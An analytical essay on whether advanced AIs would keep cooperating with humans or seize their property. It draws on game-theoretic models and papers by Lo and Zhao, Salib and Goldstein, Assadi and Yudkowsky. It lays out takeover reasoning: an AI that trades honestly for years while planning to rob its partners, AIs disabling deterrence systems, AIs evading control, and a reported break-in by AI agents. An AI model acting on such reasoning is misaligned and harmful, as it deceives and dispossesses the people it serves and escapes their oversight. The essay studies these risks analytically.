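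Lo and Zhao model this with two types of human. Targeters spend resources telling AIs apart so they can choose which to restore, while the others restore AIs at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AIs, targeters have fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and so does the AIs' helpfulness. If targeters receive some extra benefit, targeting can survive, but it may require enough targeters at the start. In the worked example, selection favours AIs that give no help until about 59% of people are targeters.

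Inheritance is an odd way to model this, because people can quickly change how they choose an AI. They can also pay for public goods together, as when taxes fund food inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But their account of the incentive is sound, and it suggests that leaving the job to individual customers would probably not work.

### When some help is too little

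Selection could favour some helping and still leave humans worse off. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances increase human population growth, that self-directed ones reduce it, and that both effects strengthen as the number of AIs per person rises. If these effects have no limit, the share of instances that humans need to be aligned is the harm from a self-directed instance divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from an aligned one. If the harm is half the benefit, humans need a third of instances to be aligned.

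In one set of their simulations, the required share is 0.32, and the failure rate and cost of helping are the same as in the example. The favoured share of 0.39 would be enough, but it drops below 0.32 once self-restoration exceeds 6% of human capacity. Between 6% and 34%, AIs would still help humans, but too little. If the AI population could also outgrow the human one without assistance, the human population would eventually shrink towards zero.

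AIs that can't restore themselves at all are less dangerous in the model, even if they help very little. As the human population falls, it can restore fewer of them. Failures then reduce the number of AIs, and humans recover.

If AIs can restore themselves, whether humans flourish or die out may depend on luck. In two simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, humans flourished in the one with five failures during the first human generation and died out in the one with a single failure in that period. The five early failures slowed the AIs' growth, which gave humans time to become numerous enough for their help to matter. In 52% of 1,000 simulated sequences of failures, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations.

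### How much the model can support

The paper is a theoretical preprint, and its least certain part is the effect of AIs on human population growth. Lo and Zhao assume this effect rather than deriving it from how people earn, spend or share resources, so their predictions about human survival are weaker than their results about which AIs multiply. They also have no record of past failures from which to estimate *p*, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

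The insurance argument assumes that instances of a lineage decide independently whether to help. Copies of one model might instead all do the same thing, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either always helping or never helping. With the numbers in the example, it favours always helping if the lineage can't restore itself, but never helping once its capacity to restore itself exceeds about 2.4% of human capacity. For independent instances, that threshold is 34%. Real copies may fall somewhere between acting independently and acting identically. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part.

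Selection could also be slow. If the lineage with the favoured share in the example starts out 1% as numerous as a selfish rival, it needs at least 67 cycles on average, or 17 to 67 years, to catch up. Developers can redesign a model much faster, so for some decades their choices, and any helpful habits that AIs keep from training, could matter more than which lineages multiply fastest. Lo and Zhao find that human control over which AIs get copied can favour real helpfulness but also pretence or evasion, and that its effects may fade after the control ends.

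The AIs in the model also don't anticipate anything. An AI that did could behave like the selfish player in a repeated game and help humans only until it had built its own repair systems.

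## Would more powerful AIs trade with humans or take what they own?

An AI that no longer gains from cooperating with humans can stop cooperating, and people would keep their land, buildings and machines. A powerful enough AI could take those things instead. Ricardo's argument assumes that nobody can take what others own, so it can't be used to predict which the AI would choose.

A selfish AI would compare what it gains from trading with humans to what it gains from taking their assets. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to the AI, and its discount factor is 0.95. The present value of trading forever is then 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The humans' assets are worth 100 to the AI, but seizing them would cost 90 in weapons, damage and the risk of defeat, leaving a gain of 10, so the AI does better to trade. If the value of trade falls to 0.2 a year, its present value is only 4, and the AI gains more by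 seizing the assets.

The AI switches from trading to taking when trade falls below 0.5 a year. At 0.4, both sides still gain from every exchange, so people who checked only whether the AI was gaining from trade would wrongly think they were safe. Taking can also become the better choice for the AI even if the value of trade stays the same. If better weapons reduce the AI's losses from conflict from 90 to 70, it gains 30 by taking and 20 by trading.

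An AI that expects trade to decline could also trade now and take later. Suppose trade brings in 1 in the first year and shrinks by 10% a year, while an attack would bring in 10, and 10 next year is worth 9.5 today. The AI then loses 0.5 by postponing the attack for a year, and trade brings in more than that until the eighth year. An AI that planned from the start to rob its partners would therefore deal honestly with them for seven years.

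Patience may not favour cooperation here, although it usually does in repeated games. If assets worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.95 yield 5 a year, they are worth 500 at a discount factor of 0.99, where trade is worth 100. If conflict still causes a one-time loss of 90, taking the assets is worth 410. An AI that cares about the distant future therefore has less reason to avoid the losses from a single war, unless the war permanently reduces what the assets produce.

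### Land that is worth more than its occupants' work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks superintelligences would take what humans own rather than trade for it. He argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He is replying to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

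An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who would like it. Similarly, an AI might not leave the gap, even though it would lose very little by doing so.

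To trade for Earth's sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with that sunlight itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares the offer to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of pleasure from it, he won't pay that much if a shop sells the same biscuit for less.

Ricardo's argument doesn't compare the value of people's labour with the value of the land they live on. Suppose a family's work is worth $3,000 a year to an AI, and their farm would earn $10,000 a year under solar panels. An AI that respected the family's ownership could rent the farm, and they could live on the rent. An AI that could take the farm for nothing would gain $10,000 a year and lose only the $3,000 from the family's work. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, for whom trading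 with the people there was not always more profitable than taking their land.

Some people hope that an AI would be content with a small share of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answers that companies would replace an easygoing AI with a more profitable one that pursued its goals harder. This is a good reason to expect companies to build persistent AIs, but a weaker reason to expect those AIs to want resources for themselves, because an AI can work tirelessly on the tasks it gets and want nothing beyond them.

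The comparison with Arnault also leaves out the effort and risk of taking something from others. Arnault already owns his $77, whereas an AI would have to take sunlight that people already receive. Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers, partly because the police might catch him. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for an AI that nobody can resist and that doesn't care about people, but a weaker AI might have to spend far more than $77 to seize $77 worth of sunlight.

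### Peace through small contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a Virginia Law Review article by a law professor and a philosopher, is about AIs of this intermediate strength. These AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, plan strategically, and might win a war against humanity but couldn't count on it. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would be safer if the law let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

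Under current law an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans who realise this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as human attacks, and assume that an attack by either side would aim to disable the other permanently.

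They call this situation the state of nature and compare it with a world where AIs can make contracts. The payoffs are invented.

| What the two sides do | State of nature | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each from every contract, for as long as they trade |

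In the state of nature, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of nothing against an aggressive one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would solve this, because humans lose whatever AIs gain from it. In their example, an AI with this right works for humans and gets 1,500, while the humans get 3,500, which is enough to keep the peace. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Those minimums add up to more than 4,000, so no division would work.

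Contracts can make both sides better off, for example if an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small contracts like this one at a time, although they could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would survive a breach. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side has earned a total payoff of 5,001 after 1,667 contracts, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. They conclude that both sides would do best to keep trading. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking.

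Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither study concerned a group whose work had become worthless to the other side.

The figure of 1,667 contracts is misleading because the model sets an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it had to give up everything it had earned from trade. The article's appendix works through a three-round version in which each honoured contract adds 4 and attacking a peaceful partner gives a total of 10. An AI that trades in all three rounds gets 12, so it has no reason to attack in the last round. But if it could keep the 8 it had already earned and gain 10 more by attacking,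 it would get 18. A real AI would presumably keep its earnings, so it would compare the gains from attacking only with the value of future contracts.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of contracts required. This is true only if the AI is patient enough or trades often enough. With one contract a year and a discount factor of 0.95, all future contracts together are worth at most 60, however long the trade lasts. With one contract a day and the same annual discount factor, they are worth up to about 21,300. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade in a year compared with what an attack would yield, which can't be determined from the model because its payoffs are invented.

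### What happens to the model when human work loses value

Salib and Goldstein accept that the long-run peace in their model depends on human work. AIs might also trade for land and other resources, but only until they had bought what they wanted. If humans then had nothing else to sell, the AIs' best strategy would again be to seize what humans owned.

Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay useful for longer than many people think. Robots may remain worse than human hands at some delicate jobs. They also adopt Smith's argument about scarce computing power. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and pays people to maintain its servers. Like Smith, they make an exception for energy, because an AI short of power would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and let humans starve.

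But trade can benefit both sides and still not prevent an attack. In the version with daily contracts, an AI does better by attacking once each contract is worth less than about 0.70 to it, even though it would still gain from every contract. In Restrepo's long run, where the owners of the computers gain nothing from employing people, trade would give an AI no reason to stay at peace.

The peace also becomes more fragile before it disappears. Let *V* be the present value of future trade to the AI, and let *q* be the probability that humans will trade and not attack. Trading gives the AI *qV*, and attacking gives it 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). The AI does better to trade only if

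$$q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}$$

If future trade is worth 10,000, the AI will stay peaceful only if it thinks there is at least about a 17% chance that humans will too. That threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 91% if it is worth 5,100. With a threshold of 91%, a false rumour that humans were planning a shutdown could start a war that neither side wanted.

Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous. This would cost humans some profit, so it would be credible evidence that they intended to trade. That could raise *q*, which might matter a lot while trade is still valuable. But it would not raise *V*, and once *V* falls below 5,000, no amount of trust is enough.

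### Promises that a growing power can't make

Even when an AI would gain by taking, both sides could do better by making a deal. In the opening example, the AI would gain 10 by seizing assets worth 100 in a conflict that costs it 90. If trade has fallen to 0.2 a year, making it worth 4 overall, humans could give the AI a little over 6. The AI would then get more than 10 in total, and the humans would keep nearly 94.

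In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that settlements that both sides prefer to war exist under very broad conditions, so the puzzle is why rational states ever fight. Baliga and Sjostrom likewise argue that an unequal balance of power can't explain war by itself, because the expected loser could pay the expected winner instead of fighting.

A settlement can avoid war and still leave the weaker side with very little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, and by settling they can also divide the 20% that war would have destroyed. If the AI's chance of winning were 95%, it would expect 76% from fighting and humans would expect 4%. A settlement could then leave humans with between 4% and 24%.

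*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises Fearon's two main reasons why rational states fight. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to an agreement. The essay applies this to states racing to build superintelligence, but the commitment problem could also arise between humans and an AI that is growing stronger.

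Suppose humans own assets worth 100. If they fight the AI this year, they will win, but the war will destroy half of what they own. By next year the AI could take everything at a cost of 30, so it could demand 70 and leave the humans with 30. Ignoring discounting, the humans do better to attack now and keep 50.

Both sides would prefer an agreement that the AI will ask for only 40 next year, because the humans would keep 60 and the AI would not be destroyed. But nothing would stop the AI from demanding 70 next year. The humans know this, so they attack, even if the AI is sincere when it makes the promise.

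Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism explains wars to stop a rival growing stronger, wars that begin because striking first gives an advantage, and wars over things that affect future bargaining power. He gives Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis as an example of the last. Humans who paid an AI in power stations or data centres could face this last problem, because each payment would make the next demand harder to refuse.

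Salib and Goldstein think contract rights largely avoid the problem because they make both sides richer. Contracts do give humans more to lose by attacking early. But an AI can also spend its earnings on weapons or making itself more capable, so trade could speed up the shift in power that humans fear.

They acknowledge this risk and propose laws to limit it. AIs would lose their rights if they improved themselves without human oversight, or used their wealth to buy weapons or political influence. They would also have to tell regulators what they used their computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation hadn't yet done any harm. These laws could work only while humans were still strong enough to punish the AIs that broke them.

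Salib and Goldstein add that, at worst, AI rights would delay a war that would otherwise start at once. They recognise that a delay would be harmful if humans could win the early war but not the later one. Their claim that war would otherwise start at once comes from the payoffs they chose, and they note that one could instead model the state of nature as a game in which mutual restraint is already an equilibrium.

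### Making conquest expensive

Humans can deter a war, even if they couldn't win it, if taking their property would cost more than the property is worth. In the opening example, with trade at 0.2 a year, any extra cost above 6 would be enough.

An AI with a lot to lose is easier to deter. If its possessions are worth 1,000 to it, a 1% chance of losing them by attacking adds 10 to its expected loss from an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that even an unreliable way of shutting AIs down could help keep the peace. They also suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were attacked. Losing these chips might hurt AIs badly but people much less, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

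As human work loses value, humans need stronger deterrence to protect what they own. If an AI could seize assets worth 100 but would lose trade worth 20 by doing so, a further loss of 80 from conflict is enough to deter it. If the trade is worth nothing, the loss from conflict has to reach 100. Humans may also be becoming less able to inflict such losses, because the AIs that replace them at work could also be running the power stations, factories and weapons.

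In the opening example, the AI would lose the equivalent of nine-tenths of the spoils by fighting and could gain something from trade, but it does better by taking what humans own. This shows that Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they argue that the incentives for peace would fail only for an extremely powerful AI, one that would lose almost nothing in a conflict or had almost no limits on what it could do.

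Threats of destruction are also unlikely to deter small thefts. Humans might well wreck the world's chip factories to stop a conquest, but they would be very unlikely to do it over a single farm, so an AI that took one farm at a time might never provoke them. An automatic system could retaliate without hesitation, but it could also go off by mistake. AIs would have a reason to disable it first, and humans might mistake a fault in it for the start of an attack.

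### Cherokee removal and Tasmania

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses history to argue that powerful societies have gained less from taking everything than people suppose. He considers the removal of the Cherokees from the south-eastern United States and the British colonisation of Tasmania.

By the late 1820s the Cherokees had farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government removed them anyway, relying on a treaty that a small faction had signed without the Cherokee government's approval. In 1838 and 1839 soldiers forced about 16,000 people to move to what is now Oklahoma. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died, though this number is uncertain.

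Assadi calls it highly debatable whether removal served American interests, even leaving morality aside. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to adopt more efficient farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Assadi thinks this policy was working well for the Cherokees until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racist ideology and partly because the government had too few police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

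This reading is too favorable to Jefferson's policy, which used trade partly as a means of getting Native American land. In an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, Jefferson hoped that influential Native Americans would fall into debt at government trading posts and give up land to pay what they owed.

A policy can also harm a country while profiting the people who demand it. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt describes the planters who wanted Native land for cotton and the northern investors who helped finance its purchase. Georgia distributed Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery. Those who gained the land didn't pay most of the costs of later wars. Similarly, AIs as a group might lose by robbing humans while the particular AIs that did it gained, and the other AIs might be no better at stopping them than the federal government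 was at stopping settlers.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors. He argues that the British couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In his account, the British killed most of the Tasmanians in a short war and sent the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

Historians dispute much of this. Colonists wanted the island's grasslands for sheep, and in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s Aboriginal fighters killed around 200 of them. The colonial government then sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the survivors, and he persuaded many of them to go to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of disease. In 1846 some of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement and had not been prisoners. The historian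 Henry Reynolds takes this as evidence of a negotiated settlement that the colony failed to honour. Thousands of people in Tasmania today have Aboriginal ancestors, so the Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out.

If Reynolds is right, Tasmania is an example of the commitment problem. The government negotiated with the Aboriginal Tasmanians because they could still harm the colony. Once they had left their land, they no longer could, and they had no way to make the government keep its side of the agreement.

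Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to take human property if a separate and very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, and less likely if many different AIs gradually join human organisations. The Tasmanian case fits this conclusion better than the Cherokee case. The Cherokees lost their land even though they had traded with Americans for generations, adopted many American institutions and won in the US Supreme Court.

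In both places the newcomers wanted the land more than the work of the people who lived on it. Enslaved people grew the cotton in Georgia, and convicts tended many of the sheep in Tasmania. Assadi points out that in India, by contrast, the British didn't confiscate all property, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The British raised much of their revenue in India by taxing land that Indians farmed, so they would have lost that revenue if they had driven the farmers away. Humans whose work had lost its value would lack that protection, though they would begin with far more power to resist than the Tasmanians had.

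## Would AIs respect human property to keep their own secure?

An AI strong enough to seize human property might still leave it alone, because other AIs would see the seizure and wonder whether their property was next. This could protect humans even if they were neither useful nor dangerous, as long as they owned things under the same rules that protected what the AIs owned.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* is built on this idea. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, thinks the law should let AIs refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. He means future AIs whose goals stay much the same across situations, and he doesn't think the models of early 2026 qualify. The peace Salib and Goldstein describe depends on AIs wanting to buy human work, but Assadi wants an argument that still holds when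 every human lives on income from property instead of work.

### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson had a similar idea in *Prefer law to values* (2009). At a workshop he had just attended, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they were worrying about the wrong thing. In his analogy, someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where employers value her skills, the things she likes are cheap, and her life and belongings are safe, rather than choosing by a survey of its people's opinions. If she is retiring, she cares less about employers.

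Hanson thinks people living among vastly more capable robots would be like retirees. They would have few skills to sell, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their savings. He expects the robots' economy to be so rich that those savings would buy a comfortable life, provided the robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves.

The comparison explains what humans would need, but it is less clear about why they would get it. A pensioner who moves to Portugal is safe partly because the Portuguese have ageing parents and will grow old themselves, reasons that may not apply to AIs. One of Hanson's readers also objected that if people could build robots that valued obeying the law, they could presumably give them other good values too.

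*Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests why robots might uphold the law without valuing it. The essay describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Suppose a hundred equally strong robots live alongside ten helpless humans. A robot that robbed a human would have to face the other 99. To rob humans safely, it would first have to recruit a majority, and every robot it approached would have a reason to report it.

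If a majority robbed a minority and got away with it, its members would then belong to a smaller group that had just seen such a robbery succeed. Many of them might be in the next minority, so even they would have reason to worry. This reasoning doesn't require robots to feel any sympathy for humans.

### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's non-federal property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They have more than enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would start to wonder whose property would be taken next. People would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

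This is plausible. Dividing $1 trillion among the roughly 340 million people in the rest of the country would give each about $3,000, and a small but lasting loss of confidence would be enough to cost them more than that.

In Assadi's view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to. It doesn't depend on affection or an instinct for ownership. He points out that hunter-gatherers often made skilled hunters share their meat, using ridicule, exclusion and sometimes murder. If people could learn to respect property without inheriting an instinct for it, AIs could too. An AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer to own the whole world, but it could also work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, without the risks of a revolution.

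Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that socialism would make Russia the greatest state in the world within six months. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output instead fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921.

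War Communism can't account for the whole collapse, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and had just lost millions of people in a world war. The example also concerns people who were still working. Peasants who expected soldiers to take their surplus sowed less the next spring, but humans living on dividends in an economy run by AIs would produce nothing they could withhold. War Communism therefore illustrates well what AIs would lose if they came to fear for their own property, but it doesn't show whether robbing humans would cause that fear.

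### Three kinds of AI

Filan presses Assadi on this question, suggesting that humans might produce nothing by 2100, so their property rights would no longer encourage useful work. An American can also imagine himself in an Alaskan's place much more easily than a very capable AI could imagine itself in a human's.

Assadi replies by imagining three types of AI that all do useful work. Type A is the least capable, type B is better and type C is best. If the others rob the humans, the type A AIs will notice that they are now the weakest group.

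Filan answers that type A AIs are still useful, so the AIs could adopt a rule that only those who produce nothing lose their property. Humans would lose theirs under this rule, while type A AIs would be spared.

Assadi's best reply is that type A won't be useful forever. Better AIs will eventually replace it, and then it will live on savings, as humans do. A rule that allows others to rob the useless is bad for anyone who expects to retire. He notes that this rule resembles the slogan "those who don't work shall not eat" from the time of War Communism.

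Suppose, for illustration, that type A's property is worth 400 and its share of the humans' assets would be worth 20. If it joins the robbery, it will lose everything on the day it becomes obsolete. If it doesn't, its property will be safe. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, losing 400 in 30 years is as bad as losing about 86 today. That is more than the 20 it would gain, so it should defend the humans. This holds as long as type A expects to become obsolete within about 58 years.

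But stronger AIs might rob type A later regardless of what happened to the humans. If defending humans lowers the chance of this by only ten percentage points, type A has a reason to defend them only if it expects to become obsolete within about 13 years. Type A could also spend its savings before it becomes obsolete, leaving nothing to steal. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips could spend the last of its savings on them on its final day of work.

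The bargain looks better for humans as AIs get richer. If type A owned 4,000 and could still gain only 20, it would lose by joining the robbery if doing so raised its risk of losing its own property by even half a percentage point. Human rentiers might therefore be safest when they own a very small share of a very large economy. This holds only if robbing them creates some danger for the AIs, however slight.

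The argument also requires AIs to expect that they will become obsolete. Filan points out that progress might end once AIs did as much with each atom as physics allows. Assadi thinks changes in fashion or in how companies organise themselves could still put some AIs out of work, though he calls this very speculative. He also wonders whether AIs might want to retire. Filan doubts that anyone would build them that way, and Assadi doesn't rely on the idea.

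AIs might also avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan replies that developers can design an AI to be easy to improve, whereas evolution didn't design the brain that way. Filan's reply is convincing, and it weakens the argument considerably, because an AI that expects to be upgraded whenever it falls behind has much less in common with a retired human.

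### If the best AIs have nothing to fear

The most capable AIs might be sure that nobody would ever rob them. Assadi argues that they could still lose by robbing humans, because they would employ or trade with AIs that were less sure of their own safety. In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. The weaker AIs might go on strike if the best ones robbed the humans.

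The weaker AIs would have to act together to strike, but each could ask for higher pay on its own. An AI that saves all its pay and sees a 10% chance of losing it needs about 11% more to expect to keep the same amount. If the weaker AIs together earned 400 a year, their employers would have to pay about 44 more a year. Assets worth 100 taken from humans would cover the increase for a little over two years.

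Filan replies that the best AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the seized computers. Conquering Alaska didn't let Americans increase their own numbers so easily. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, which is much easier than destroying land. Assadi adds that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the winners would have to build replacements.

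Filan thinks the first answer depends on how well owners learn to protect their computers, which nobody knows yet. The second answer does little to protect the weaker AIs' property, because the winners could build new small models that owned nothing.

The risk that at least one AI tries to seize human property also grows with the number of AIs. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying, and that one seizure could encourage others. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 AIs acting independently tries is about 39%. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system.

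### One AI, or many acting as one

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon human property rights if another arrangement would benefit them more than switching to it would harm them. He considers three alternatives: a single superintelligence owns everything, only AIs with superhuman coordination skills have rights, or only AIs have rights.

A single superintelligence that could do everything itself would not need to reassure anyone that their property was safe, so robbing humans would set no precedent that mattered. Such a system could emerge if AIs began improving their own software at an accelerating rate. To judge how likely this is, Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below one.

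Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above one as below it. But researchers had growing supplies of chips and data during that period, and a sudden acceleration in software would have to happen without new chips or outside data. He therefore puts the chance of such an acceleration at only 5 to 10%. He made that estimate before Claude began to lead much more of Anthropic's research in 2026. That change isn't a measurement of *r*, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on his estimate.

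He expects a gradual transition instead, because AIs' abilities are so uneven. A model might solve olympiad mathematics problems but fail to book a flight, so AIs and humans would work together for a long time. During that time AIs would acquire property under human law, and they would depend on that law by the time human work became obsolete.

The argument fails if AIs coordinate perfectly, even if there are many of them. They could agree to take everything humans owned but never rob one another, so no AI would have to worry about the precedent. Assadi doubts they could do this, because hidden information and the commitment problem can stop even rational parties from reaching a deal. Some people expect AIs to solve this by sharing their source code, but Assadi points out that a neural network's workings are opaque even to the network itself. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce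 their agreements, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

AIs that coordinated imperfectly, but far better than humans, are a harder case. Assadi compares them with Amazon, which organises hundreds of thousands of people using methods that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but still doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi concludes that humans could keep the rights they understood, even if AIs had more complicated arrangements among themselves, as long as both had started in the same legal system.

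This example assumes the protection it is supposed to explain. If Amazon robbed the ice cream seller, it would face police and courts that are stronger than it is. Judges, police officers and Amazon's own staff are also much more similar to him than AIs would be to humans.

Filan suggests that if fear of setting a bad precedent restrained the strong, people might stop killing pigs so that AIs would one day spare people. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone else's life, so there is no reciprocity to preserve, and that most people have never considered how AIs might bear on their treatment of pigs, whereas AIs would know from the start that more capable AIs were coming. But Filan observes that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Most of these people, who have thought a great deal about more capable AIs, evidently don't expect those AIs to copy how they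 treat pigs.

Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. By these rough figures, property rights would remove only about half of the risk. Much of the rest comes from the possibility that a single AI suddenly becomes dominant.

### Taking eggs from a hen

The most serious alternative to the present system is a rule that gives property rights only to AIs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, in 2025. Its online supplement includes a reply to arguments like Assadi's, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*

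The supplement argues that an AI could take human property without losing the trust of other AIs, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from people. Two AIs that promised to leave each other's property alone wouldn't also need to agree that humans owned most of the Earth, if humans couldn't resist much.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* had already identified this weakness in its own argument. If the line between the victims and everyone else is obvious enough, robbing the victims can look like "a good stopping point on a slippery slope". An obvious line also makes the robbery easier to organise, because each AI can guess that the others will take the AIs' side and nobody has to recruit a majority.

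Whether type A would defend humans therefore depends on which rule it thinks the robbery establishes.

| Rule that the robbery establishes | Who could lose their property next | Does type A have a reason to defend humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have no property rights | No AI | No |
| Those who produce nothing have no property rights | Any AI that becomes obsolete | Yes, if it expects to become obsolete soon enough |
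| The weak have no property rights | Type A, immediately | Yes |

Assadi's argument works only if AIs fear the second or third rule. The first rule seems at least as natural, because humans differ from every AI in what they are made of, how fast they think and how they came to exist. Assadi answers that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and he asks why coalitions wouldn't mix humans and AIs. A company with human shareholders and AI managers might well side with its own people against a rival AI. He thinks the surest way to turn AIs against humans as a group would be to deny AIs rights, and he cites the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804, after a successful slave revolt.

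The law can make the division between humans and AIs more or less obvious. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends having many different kinds of robot, mixtures of human and machine, and friendships and trade between the groups. It warns against giving humans and robots separate laws. These measures could make the division less obvious, but they would have to keep doing so after trade with humans had lost its value.

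The supplement also argues that AIs wouldn't have to judge one another by how they treated humans. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could check their honesty, or supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi's point about back doors applies here too. If AIs couldn't reliably inspect each other, they would have to judge each other by past behaviour, and a history of robbing humans might count against an AI. If inspection did work, type A might discover that type C was willing to rob any AI that had stopped being useful. Type A would then have a reason to oppose type C without waiting to see what happened to humans. It could do so by defending humans, but it might prefer an agreement that protected only retired AIs.

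Finally, the supplement imagines a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions by running across a board marked with options. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but it is safe to predict that the humans would soon be in charge. The example makes a persuasive case that humans would take over the decisions, but a weaker one that they would take the property. Infants and people with severe dementia can own houses and shares that others manage for them, and most of those managers don't steal. But this is partly because other capable adults are watching, and those adults care about the owners or expect to need the same protection one day.

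### Secure property in a slave society

Property can be secure for some people while the law denies it to others, as it was for about two centuries under American slavery. Southern courts enforced mortgages, wills and contracts of sale, many of which treated human beings as the property. In 1860 slaveholders held nearly four million people, whom they valued at roughly $3 billion, more than all the country's railways and factories combined. Buyers paid such prices because they trusted the law to protect what they bought.

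Enslaved people couldn't legally own anything. In 1705 Virginia's assembly ordered parish officials to seize the horses, cattle and pigs that enslaved people had acquired, sell them, and spend the money on the parish poor. The historian Edmund Morgan, in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975), treats this as one of several measures that encouraged poor white Virginians to identify with rich ones. There is little sign that the seizures made poor whites fear for their own cattle, since they could tell from the racial line that they wouldn't be next.

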